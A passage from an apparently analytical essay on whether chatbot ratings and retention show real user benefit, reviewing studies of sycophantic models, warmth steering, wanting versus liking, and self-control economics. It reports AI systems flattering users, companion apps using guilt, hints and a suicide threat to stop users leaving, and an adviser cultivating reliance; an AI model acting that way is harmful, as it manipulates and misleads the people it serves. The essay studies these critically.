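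Participants also gave reasons for their choice. Those who chose the flattering model were more likely than either other group to say that their model understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging model to say that theirs was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging model were more likely than those who chose the flattering one to say that theirs gave the most objective advice. The groups did not differ detectably in how often they said that their model gave the most useful advice.

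Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that people picked the flattering model because it made them feel understood, not because of the quality of its advice. The first claim is well supported, but the second goes too far. People who chose the flattering model credited it with the most useful advice about as often as people who chose other models credited theirs. If, for example, 40% of each group gave that reason, then 40% of the people who chose flattery did think its advice was the best. They may have been wrong, since the flattering model's advice in Study 4 was more self-focused and less considerate of other people than the other models' advice.

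Study 5 also had no equivalent of the candid model. The neutral model avoided taking sides, and the challenging one looked for flaws whatever the user said. A participant who was in the right could get clear confirmation only from the flattering model. Some of the 273 might have preferred a candid model if they could have tried one.

### Do users mistake agreement for quality?

The best evidence that users pick the chatbot that agrees with them comes from Cheng and colleagues. Participants rated the flattering replies higher in quality and often described flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", not realizing that the models were only echoing them. In the second experiment, flattery also swayed people more if they thought its source was objective.

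A study by Hall and Hart provides partly contrary evidence. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes the experiment, which appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Each of the 438 participants picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it once with one of three chatbots: one that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with default settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The default model had much the same effect as the validating one.

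People felt that they learned less from the validating chatbot, so agreement did not make it seem better in every way. This doesn't show that they knowingly gave up learning for pleasure, because each person used only one chatbot and could not compare. Lee also points out that the experiment measured signs of engagement, not whether people went on to make better decisions.

Question wording may explain why the studies seem to disagree. Flattering chatbots do better when researchers ask about something broad, such as the quality of a reply or how helpful a conversation was. This advantage disappears or reverses when the question is narrower, such as whether users learned something or gained new perspectives. Users seem able to tell comfort from information when a question separates the two. A thumbs-up button doesn't separate them, so a firm that relies on it will tend to overestimate how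 good users think the advice was.

Dan Jurafsky, one of Cheng's co-authors, told Fortune (2026) that flattering replies affect users even when they recognise the model as sycophantic. He was referring to how much flattery changes users' views of their conflict, so recognising it could still change which model they pick.

### The value of feeling understood

Some users see the flattery and like it anyway, as the title of TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits* suggests. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes research which found that feeling understood and validated tends to make people feel close to a chatbot. In Study 4, feeling understood was the factor most strongly linked to the shift towards AI advice. It accounted statistically for 59% of the shift, while perceived helpfulness accounted for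 48%. These shares overlap, so the trial cannot separate how much people valued the company from how much they valued the advice.

Participants in Study 4 noticed whether their model validated or challenged them, but that doesn't show what they meant by feeling understood. When the woman says the flattering model understood her best, she may mean that she felt understood, and she can hardly be wrong about that. She may also mean that the model grasped her situation, which is doubtful if it would have agreed with any account she gave. If she learned that it would have, the feeling might fade, as the pleasure of a compliment does when we learn that the speaker compliments everyone, or she might still enjoy it. None of these experiments told users how often each model agrees with people and then let them choose.

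Feeling understood is a benefit even if it leads to nothing else. An expert told TechRadar that validation can help people accept their experiences and acknowledge their pain, but becomes dangerous when it encourages harmful behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues object that the feeling brought none of the wider benefits of being understood by other people. But we don't expect a good film to make anyone humbler or closer to their friends. If the woman wanted some comfort before bed, she got it, and the negative effects measured on users in the three-week trial were small. This defence is weaker if she wanted to know who was right, because she will act on the answer and her friend will bear some of the consequences.

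The preference is also far from universal. In Study 5, 45.4% of participants chose a model that did not flatter them, so a firm that served everyone the most flattering model would be ignoring a large minority. *Designed to Agree*, from the newsletter Tech and Social Cohesion, cites a survey in which respondents said they wanted more challenge and correction from AI, although people may like the idea of being challenged more than the experience. Users can also dislike empathy, though it isn't the same as agreement. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) reports a pilot study of exercise-coaching chatbots in which participants typically found the version without empathy more enjoyable and satisfying. The empathetic version gave longer replies and expressed empathy in every message.

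### The pull of the moment

In Study 5, participants had only three turns with each model and chose between them as soon as the chats ended. Three turns is long enough to feel understood, but hardly long enough to find out whether advice is any good. The short chats and the immediate choice both favour whichever model feels best straight away.

Study 4 rules out the simplest version of this explanation, that flattery appeals only because it is new. Flattery kept its lead for three weeks, and people felt more understood as time went on. But most of those ratings came at the end of a conversation, so they measure how people felt just after chatting. None of the experiments compared a choice made straight after a chat with one made later, on a calm day, so they can't show whether the preference would last until then.

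The fall in social satisfaction doesn't settle this either. Someone trying three models for a few minutes each could not have foreseen it. If she would have chosen differently had she known, she was mistaken about the consequences, and she could have made that mistake no matter how calm she was.

An experiment could separate the explanations by telling some participants how often each model sides with its users, and asking some to choose the next day instead of immediately. If the information alone changed their choices, many of them had misunderstood what they were getting. If the delay alone changed their choices, impulse would be the more likely cause, provided that participants had not yet acted on the advice. If neither changed their choices, the firm would have good reason to think that users value being understood and know what they are choosing.

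Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing labels, prompts to reflect and warnings about later effects. They think offering users a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough, because most people in Study 5 chose flattery when they had alternatives. But those participants chose between Models A, B and C without knowing how any of them worked. Their choices are a reason to doubt unlabelled menus, but don't show what users would do with labelled ones.

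## Do users return to chatbots they enjoy less?

People can feel drawn to something that gives them little pleasure. Psychologists call the pull wanting and the pleasure liking. A thumbs-up is closer to a measure of liking, and a return visit to a measure of wanting. The woman who quarrelled with her friend may open the flattering model ten evenings in a row without enjoying it much, though the firm will probably assume that she does enjoy it. If wanting and liking can separate in chatbot users, higher retention doesn't show that users are enjoying themselves more.

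### Wanting and liking

The distinction comes from research on addiction. For much of the twentieth century, the usual explanation was that people start taking a drug for pleasure and keep taking it to avoid withdrawal. But nicotine gives little pleasure, cocaine causes only weak withdrawal, and people often relapse months after withdrawal ends. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed another explanation in 1993, and they review the evidence in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024).

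Experiments on rats suggested that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, drives the pursuit of rewards but does not produce the pleasure of getting them. Most researchers at the time believed that it produced pleasure. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two brain regions involved in reward never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they still licked their lips as usual when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. When experimenters stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food harder but showed no more pleasure in eating it.

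In a more extreme experiment, researchers stimulated part of a rat's brain whenever it met a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two shocks. But these rats kept going back to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it, even though the shocks still hurt.

Robinson and Berridge propose that repeated drug use can sensitise the dopamine system in vulnerable people. Cues such as the sight of the drug then trigger stronger urges, an effect that can last for years after the person stops taking it. In their theory, wanting grows while liking may fall or stay the same. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which people who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

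Some of the best human evidence comes from Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine. Even apathetic patients give normal ratings to the taste of milkshakes. But up to 45% of patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. Some patients also crave far more of their medication than their doctors prescribe, without liking it any more than other patients do.

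People may not notice this kind of wanting. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both were worthless and that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. As *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains, "wanting" in this theory differs from the everyday sense of the word and need not involve a conscious goal. If the woman decides at lunch to ask the chatbot for advice that evening, she wants to in the everyday sense. Her wanting is closer to what Robinson and Berridge mean if she reaches for the app whenever her friend's name appears on her phone, whether or not she expects it to help.

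### How far the theory reaches beyond drugs

Robinson and Berridge developed the theory for drugs, but they now believe that sensitisation can also develop without drugs in some vulnerable people. In brain scans, some compulsive gamblers and binge eaters respond unusually strongly to cues for gambling or food, as drug users do to drug cues. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on drugs, because scans of people who already have a problem can't show whether sensitisation caused it.

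Even with drugs, the theory is meant to explain only a minority of users. Robinson and Berridge say that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted. The theory also has a long-standing rival, opponent-process theory, which holds that each pleasure sets off an opposing distress that grows with repetition, so that people eventually take the drug for relief. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs for relief, but point out that people also relapse when they aren't distressed. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* calls their theory useful but incomplete, because it pays little attention to what normally restrains motivation.

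None of this research involved chatbots, which act on brain chemistry less directly than cocaine does. The drug studies show that wanting and liking can separate, but only studies of chatbot users can show whether this happens with chatbots.

### A month with a warm chatbot

The closest test so far comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They wanted to vary how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user, as a drug trial varies the dose.

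A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and processes them in a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add at one layer to strengthen or weaken a chosen trait in the model's replies. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship and the other avoided it. The relationship-seeking replies showed humour and emotion, claimed life experiences and expressed an interest in the user. The researchers multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and added it to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta. This produced five versions, from very cold to very warm, with the ordinary model in the middle.

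The researchers could have instructed a model to be warm, but users can override an instruction by asking for a different style. In simulated chats, such requests shifted strongly steered models by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults were due to chat with one randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Researchers also randomly assigned half the participants to personal topics and half to UK policy, and gave half of them a model that remembered earlier chats. Another 1,506 people chatted once and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

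After each chat, participants rated the model from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the two warm versions 11 points more engaging than the two cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session as people tired of them, and ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 as people got used to them. Participants rated warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout.

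Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking chatbots over time. They are right about the size of the preference, but the warm versions were still ahead after a month. A firm that relied on first-day ratings would have picked the more engaging version but overestimated its lead. That error matters if warmth also has drawbacks, because a 4-point advantage outweighs fewer of them than an 11-point one.

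People found the moderately warm version, at 0.5, the most appealing and became most attached to it, while the warmest version put some of them off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model was about as warm as their Llama model would be at 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the most appealing level of warmth.

Attachment developed differently from enjoyment. Each week, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement was 6 points higher on average with the warm versions. It rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. At the end of the month, people who had used a warm version rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after adjustment for their answers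 at the start. A single chat had no detectable effect on that rating a month later.

Over the same period, people's sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and it fell faster with the warm versions. But in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a flattering model felt more understood over time. The trials used different models and asked different questions, and Kirk and colleagues' participants had more sessions. Still, because the results conflict, we can't assume that people always feel less understood as they become familiar with a chatbot.

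The warm versions lifted people's mood slightly more after each chat, although this benefit shrank over the month. They made no detectable difference to emotional health (well-being, anxiety and depression combined) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The estimate for emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), so any effect over four weeks was probably very small. This counts against the idea that people grew attached because the chatbot was improving their lives, but the warm versions also did no measurable harm to emotional or social health.

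### Did wanting separate from liking?

Kirk and colleagues argue that wanting did separate from liking, because the warm versions became less engaging while attachment to them grew. But they measured wanting as sadness when the week's conversations ended, whereas Robinson and Berridge mean an urge that cues can trigger even in someone who isn't distressed. Sadness at an ending fits the rival opponent-process theory better. The sadness also rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sad when an evening class ends without craving more classes.

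A better measure might be whether people wished between sessions that they could talk to the AI about problems. Kirk and colleagues combined this question with one about using the AI's information or advice, and called the result reliance. Warm versions raised reliance by 2.7 points, while personal topics raised it by 8.6. For someone like the woman, discussing her quarrel at all may increase reliance more than the model's warmth does.

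Participants were also paid to attend on a fixed schedule, so the trial couldn't show whether they would have returned by choice. The closest it came was on the last day, when the researchers said they would shut down the servers and participants could either leave at once or spend extra time saying goodbye. Of those who had chatted for a month, 44% said goodbye, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had chatted once. But there was no detectable difference between the warm and cold versions on average, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one, some perhaps just to be polite.

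Kirk and colleagues then fitted two lines for each person, one to their ratings of how likeable and engaging the model was and one to their weekly sadness. They sorted people by whether each line rose or fell.

| | Sadness rising | Sadness falling |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rising | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking falling | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.0% of participants whose sadness rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency formation. But the method puts every participant in one of four groups, so each group would contain about a quarter of them even if nobody's feelings had really changed and the lines sloped up or down at random.

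In the table, sadness rose for 68.2% of people and liking fell for 41.1%. If the two were unrelated, about 28% of people (0.682 × 0.411) would have ended up in the dependency group. The actual figure is lower, so sadness and liking tended to rise or fall together. In this trial, most people who grew more attached also came to enjoy the chatbot more.

The comparison between versions is better evidence, because chance decided who got which one. Kirk and colleagues express it as a number needed to harm, the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected:

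number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

For every 23 people who used a warm version rather than a cold one, one more fell into the dependency group. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25% of people with a warm version fell into the group, compared with 21% of people with a cold one. When people who discussed personal topics with a warm version were compared with people who discussed policy with a cold one, there was one more for every 11 people, or about 27% compared with 18%.

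These differences are probably real, but "harm" is a strong word for them. Ratings for the warm versions started high and slipped, while ratings for the cold ones started low and improved, so liking was bound to fall more often among people with a warm version. Someone whose rating drops from 75 to 72 can be counted in the dependency group, while someone whose rating climbs from 55 to 58 cannot, even though the first person still enjoys the chats more.

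The trial also can't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery. On a standard test, the model gave sycophantic answers 36.9% of the time when the researchers steered it strongly towards coldness and 88.6% of the time when they steered it strongly towards warmth. Both settings were more extreme than any in the trial, but the warm versions that participants used were probably also more likely to agree with them.

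### What happens when people can choose

In the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Only people who had preferred the AI rated its support above a human's. Yet talking to the AI made people more willing to choose one next time, whatever their original preference. In a separate 28-day study with 981 people, daily chats shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

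People who had avoided the AI may have found it better than they expected, though no better than a person. That explanation is simpler than the idea that they came to want the AI more without liking it more. People often change their minds after trying something because they have learned more about it. Whether a preference that a product has shaped should count for less is a moral question that these experiments can't answer.

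In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of these, 331 were still using it and 108 had stopped. People who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to have stayed. Using it for companionship or confiding in it made no detectable difference.

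People whose engagement stayed high tended to have lower well-being and to spend less time with other people in person. These links were small. The second survey measured chatbot use, social contact and well-being at the same time, so people may have turned to the app because they were lonely rather than become lonely by using it. The results give a firm reason to doubt that loyal users are thriving. But Zhang and colleagues didn't track how much people enjoyed the chats, so the results don't show that users return to something they have stopped liking.

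### Companions that plead with departing users

A product can also keep people by making it awkward to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied apps that firms market as friends or romantic partners. They had a language model play the user, exchange a few messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They repeated this 200 times on each of six apps and read the replies.

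On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure to keep the user talking. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, never did this. People confide in Flourish too, so companionship apps don't have to use such replies.

The researchers then tested five kinds of reply on 1,161 paid participants. Each person chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a scripted goodbye and could then stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

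| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

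De Freitas and colleagues report an increase in engagement of up to 14-fold. The message averages in the table suggest nearly 16-fold, but that ratio is so large because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost no messages. In absolute terms, the most effective reply kept people for another 82 seconds.

In the researchers' statistical analysis, curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the companion hinted at one more thing to say, and anger helped explain the extra messages after all five kinds of pressure. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effect. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, 75.4% of participants repeated that they were leaving. About 43% replied politely, some reassuring the chatbot as they would a person.

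A second experiment distinguished curiosity from enjoyment more directly. After a 15-minute chat, people who got the hint scored 68 out of 100 on curiosity, against 52 for those who got a neutral farewell. The two groups expected to enjoy carrying on almost equally, at 57 and 58 respectively. The hint worked just as well after a five-minute chat. If the flattering model answered the woman's good night by saying it had noticed something about her friend, she would probably stay to find out what, even if she was enjoying the chat no more than before.

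The last column of the table shows that clingy and aggressive replies made people more inclined to quit, but the hint, which kept them longest, did not. These participants had only read a short exchange, and users who met the same trick every night might tire of it. Still, a firm that relied only on complaints and cancellations to detect manipulation could easily miss it.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) gives examples from longer relationships. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults who had dated AI companions, and 13 also shared parts of their chats. One woman decided to delete her app after an exam, but the companion's farewell made her wonder whether she should. Another tried to break up with a jealous companion, and it threatened suicide. A third said that her companion blocked her during arguments, and that she used up her free messages winning it back, so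 she had to pay for more.

Chen and Hiniker say that such designs exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships. The study had few participants, and some had already posted publicly about their companions, so it can't show how common these designs are. It also can't show that the firms intended every case, though users face the same pressure either way. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character in a book.

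Some participants also valued what kept them using their companions. One man said that his companion helped his mental health and was worth $40. Another participant liked being able to complain about her boyfriend and hear that she was right, much like what the woman gets from the flattering model. Ten of the 16 relationships were ongoing, and a person could stay because of both comfort and pressure.

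### What retention measures when leaving is hard

De Freitas and colleagues studied only the minutes after a goodbye, so their results don't show whether pressure brings people back the next day or week. It could drive them away. The woman whose companion threatened suicide told Chen and Hiniker that she was now afraid to try another AI relationship. But if pressure brings people back, retention figures will include them along with people who return because they want to.

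Suppose that 1,000 people use a chatbot and 300 decide to give it up. If all 300 leave, retention is 70%. If replies from a new version persuade 60 of them to stay, retention rises to 76%. An A/B test would correctly show that the new replies caused the six-point rise. It wouldn't show that users liked the new version better, because the whole gain came from people who had decided to leave. Some of those 60 might be glad they stayed, especially if they had decided to leave in a bad mood, but the retention figure doesn't measure how many.

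Before comparing a flattering model with a candid one, a firm could give both the same plain goodbye and turn off notifications that prompt users to return. It could also leave out of the comparison anything a user writes after saying goodbye. Any remaining difference in retention would then depend more on the models themselves and less on how hard each one is to leave.

Retention would still reflect habit, usefulness and craving as well as enjoyment. If the woman's ratings fall over a month while her visits stay steady, she may be hooked on the chatbot, or it may have lost its novelty but remained useful. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people came to rate a warm model as less engaging but about as helpful, so the firm would need to ask her how engaging and how helpful she finds the chatbot.

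## Is heavy use a preference or a self-control problem?

Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her friend now spends an hour with the flattering model every evening. She may have planned to, or she may have promised herself at lunch that she wouldn't. The firm's usage data look the same either way. Economists say people have a self-control problem when they use more of something than they would have chosen in advance. Their models of heavy use differ on how often this happens and how to test for it.

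### Heavy use as a plan

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argue that even strong addictions are usually rational. By this they mean that the addict follows a consistent plan for getting the most utility over time. Their model adds up a person's past use into a stock, S, which grows with each use and fades when the person stops:

change in S = c − δS

Here c is current use and δ is the rate at which the effects of past use wear off. People are potentially addicted to something if using more of it now leads them to use more later. This requires that a larger stock of past use make further use more valuable, by enough to outweigh any increase in the future harm from that use. The addiction is harmful if the stock lowers their later utility or earnings, and beneficial if it raises them. Becker and Murphy think people can become addicted to jogging, religion and other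 people as well as to heroin.

The woman's evening chats could fit this model. If the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, she no longer has to explain the quarrel, so each chat is easier and more rewarding than the last. She may also be falling out of the habit of ringing her sister. If she foresees both effects and carries on, Becker and Murphy would say that she prefers heavy use even after taking its downsides into account.

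The model makes predictions that a firm could check. If people look ahead, they will cut back as soon as they hear that a price will rise, because using now would leave them with a habit that is about to become more expensive. A permanent price rise will reduce use more than a temporary one. Stress from an event such as a divorce or a lost job can start a habit that continues after the stress ends. The model also predicts that people will give up strong addictions abruptly rather than gradually.

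Becker and Murphy's main evidence comes from smoking. Eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on its dangers, Americans smoked 34% fewer cigarettes per person. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (1990) later fitted the model to national health survey data and also found support for it. The fall in smoking shows that many smokers cared about their future health, but someone can care about the future and still repeatedly break a resolution.

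Critics have objected that real addicts are often miserable, which seems odd if they are maximising their utility. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because something has made them unhappy, and that they would be unhappier still without the drug. The woman might say the same about her evenings with the chatbot. But the model defines rationality so broadly that it includes people who ignore the future entirely, and Becker and Murphy themselves wonder whether such people should be called rational. So heavy use could fit the model and still be bad for the user.

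A more damaging objection, associated with the philosopher Jon Elster, is that many addicts are ambivalent and want more control over themselves. People who check into alcohol clinics are restricting their own later choices, which someone following a consistent plan would have no reason to do.

In Becker and Murphy's model, the stock grows only through the user's own consumption. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) instead models a person whose reliance on an adviser grows through the adviser's messages, without the person choosing anything. If the adviser is patient enough, its best strategy is to cultivate that reliance. The woman may understand well how habits form and still not foresee what the chatbot will say to strengthen hers.

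### Plans that change overnight

In the main rival model, people make sensible plans and then break them. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives the example of an unpleasant job that takes seven hours on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. In February, almost everyone would choose the seven hours. When 1 April arrives, most people are inclined to put the job off until the 15th.

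This is an example of present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe it with a formula that Phelps and Pollak proposed in 1968 and David Laibson took up in the 1990s. Without any ordinary discounting of the future, it is

value now = u(today) + β × [u(tomorrow) + u(the day after) + …]

Here u is how good each day is for the person, and β is a number between 0 and 1. When β is below 1, today counts more than any later day, but all later days count equally. This causes a problem because each later day gets the extra weight when it becomes "today".

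Suppose the flattering model gives the woman 6 more points of comfort tonight than the candid one, but leaves her 9 points worse off tomorrow, when her friend still hasn't heard from her. Her β is 0.6. At midnight, flattery is worth 6 − 0.6 × 9 = +0.6, so she picks it. A day earlier, when both effects were in the future, it was worth 0.6 × (6 − 9) = −1.8, so she would have blocked the flattering model if she could.

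At midnight, she picks flattery only if the bias is strong enough that 6 is more than 9β, which means β must be below two-thirds. At a β of 0.7, she would choose the candid model. But a day ahead, flattery has a negative value to her whatever her β is, because the cost is larger than the comfort.

O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish sophisticated people, who know that their preferences will change, from naive people, who don't. Only a sophisticated person wants a commitment device, a restriction people place on their own later choices. If the woman is naive, she expects to choose candour tomorrow and sees no point in blocking the flattering model. So if a firm offers users a way to block it and few accept, the rest may have no self-control problem, or they may not know that they have one. O'Donoghue and Rabin think most people are partly aware that their preferences will change.

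Awareness doesn't always help. Suppose the app gives the woman one free session with a human mediator, on any evening from Monday to Thursday. She will be calmer the longer she waits, so the session is worth 4 points on Monday, 6 on Tuesday, 9 on Wednesday and 14 on Thursday. Her β is again 0.6. On Wednesday she would use the session, because it is worth 9 points that evening and she discounts Thursday's 14 points to 0.6 × 14 = 8.4.

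If she is naive, she waits on Monday and Tuesday because she expects to hold out until Thursday, then gives in on Wednesday and gets 9 points. If she is sophisticated, she knows that if she waited on Tuesday, she would give in on Wednesday. Waiting on Tuesday is therefore worth only 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 to her, so she would take the 6 points. On Monday she foresees this, so waiting is worth only 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, and she takes the 4 points, which is 5 fewer than she would get if she were naive. A firm that warned users about their weak self-control without giving them any way to limit themselves could therefore make some of them worse off.

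### Temptation that a user resists

People may also want to remove an option they never choose. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) describes someone who wants a vegetarian lunch but knows she will crave a hamburger if she sees one on the menu. She may have the willpower to order the vegetarian dish, but resisting is unpleasant, so she goes to a vegetarian restaurant.

Gul and Pesendorfer therefore look at how people rank menus. For someone who is never tempted, a menu is as good as the best thing on it, and extra options do no harm. If she prefers a menu with fewer options, something on the longer one tempts her. Under their assumptions, the value of menu A is

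U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y can be any option on the menu. The function u gives the value of an option when nothing else is available, and v measures how tempting it is. The person picks the option with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the gap between the v of the most tempting option and the v of the one she picks.

Suppose that for the woman, the candid model has u = 5 and v = 0, and the flattering model has u = 2 and v = 2.

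| Models on offer | Her choice | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Candid only | Candid | 5 + 0 − 0 = 5 |
| Both | Candid | 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 |
| Flattering only | Flattering | 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 |

She uses the candid model every evening, so she looks content with it in the firm's data. Yet she would be 2 points better off if the flattering model disappeared. If the flattering model's v rose to 4, its total would be 6, more than the candid model's 5, and she would give in and use it. The full menu would then be worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as the flattering model alone.

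Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, looked for such people in a laboratory. Participants did a tedious task, and the temptation was to read a story while they worked. They first ranked menus that did or didn't give access to the story. Some who preferred not to have access got it anyway, so Toussaert could see whether they gave in. About a quarter to a third of participants ranked the menus as Gul and Pesendorfer's model predicts for people who expect to resist temptation but find it hard. A story is a mild temptation, so the share could be quite different for a chatbot that offers sympathy after a quarrel.

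This model suggests that firms can make some users worse off by offering a flattering chatbot alongside another one. The extra option can only help someone who isn't tempted by it, but someone who is tempted has to make an effort to resist it, even on the nights when she succeeds.

### Limits and payments on smartphones

The best field evidence on self-control and digital products concerns smartphones. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in spring 2020 and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which people described as especially tempting.

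They offered randomly chosen participants a bonus of about $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the bonus ended, the bonus group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Social media use therefore seems to be habit-forming, as Becker and Murphy's model assumes. Participants had predicted these lasting effects quite accurately.

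Participants' behaviour before the bonus started fits the model much less well. They knew about the bonus three weeks in advance, and someone who foresees a habit should start cutting back straight away to make the money easier to earn later. Participants cut back modestly at most, by about 12% of what the researchers' model predicted for people who fully took their habits into account. They seem to have understood that their use was habit-forming but not to have acted on it.

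The other treatment tested for self-control problems. Allcott and colleagues gave randomly chosen participants a feature for setting daily time limits on each app, with changes taking effect the next day. Once they reached a limit, most participants could get extra time, often only after a wait of up to 20 minutes, and others couldn't get any. Although nobody earned anything for setting limits, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

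Someone who simply liked spending that much time on Instagram would have no reason to do this. Participants were also willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the feature for three weeks, and 24% valued the bonus scheme at more than they expected to earn from it, because they wanted an incentive to use their phones less. The control group underestimated their future use by about 4%, which suggests that people were slightly naive.

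The researchers' model predicts that people would use the apps for 48 minutes a day less, a fall of 31%, if their self-control problems disappeared for good. This is more than twice the 22-minute reduction they measured, because lower use today weakens the habit and so reduces use tomorrow. A brief from The Hamilton Project (2026) still attributes about one-third of use to self-control problems.

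The 31% estimate means that people would have chosen in advance to avoid almost a third of the time they spent on these apps and to keep the rest. It does not mean that 31% of users are addicted. The 16% fall is more certain than the 31%, which depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how quickly habits fade. The 31% is probably too low, because the researchers treated the limits as a complete cure for self-control problems. On the other hand, participants were volunteers during a pandemic, and the surveys led them step by step through setting limits that matched their ideal use.

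Acland and Chow (2025), in *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing*, offered players of an online game optional ways to limit their play, and only about 25% used them. The limits shortened sessions, but players kept playing the game for longer overall. Limits might therefore improve a firm's retention, if people who can control their use of a product have less reason to quit.

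People may also set limits to please researchers or because they are confused. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept the limits for 12 weeks, and that those who used the limits most also reported the most trouble with their phones. This is better evidence against confusion than against the possibility that people are overcautious and set limits they don't need. *Too much commitment?* (Ek and Samahita, 2023), an online experiment with tempting YouTube videos, found that people misjudge how much commitment they need, and that some pay for restrictions that prove unnecessary.

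Using the phone less had limited benefits. Both treatments reduced signs of addiction such as losing sleep or picking up the phone mindlessly. People in the bonus group also found it easier to concentrate. They were not detectably happier, less anxious or more satisfied with their lives.

### Products that users wish nobody had

People can have perfect self-control and still regret that a product exists. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked American college students to put a price on TikTok and Instagram, in experiments where their answers could have real consequences. Researchers usually measure a product's value by asking how much a person would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. Bursztyn and colleagues also asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, to give up each platform if other students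 at their college had to give it up too.

The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) reports that student TikTok users valued four weeks of access at an average of $55 if everyone else stayed on the app. But they would have paid an average of $24 to have the whole campus, themselves included, off TikTok for those four weeks. Including students who didn't use TikTok raised that average payment to $43. When asked why they used something they wished would disappear, students most often mentioned the fear of missing out, and some mentioned addiction.

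An A/B test would miss this because the product still exists for both groups, and the students do want TikTok while it exists. Bursztyn and colleagues call such a product a trap, since each person uses it because others do, and most would be better off if they all stopped together.

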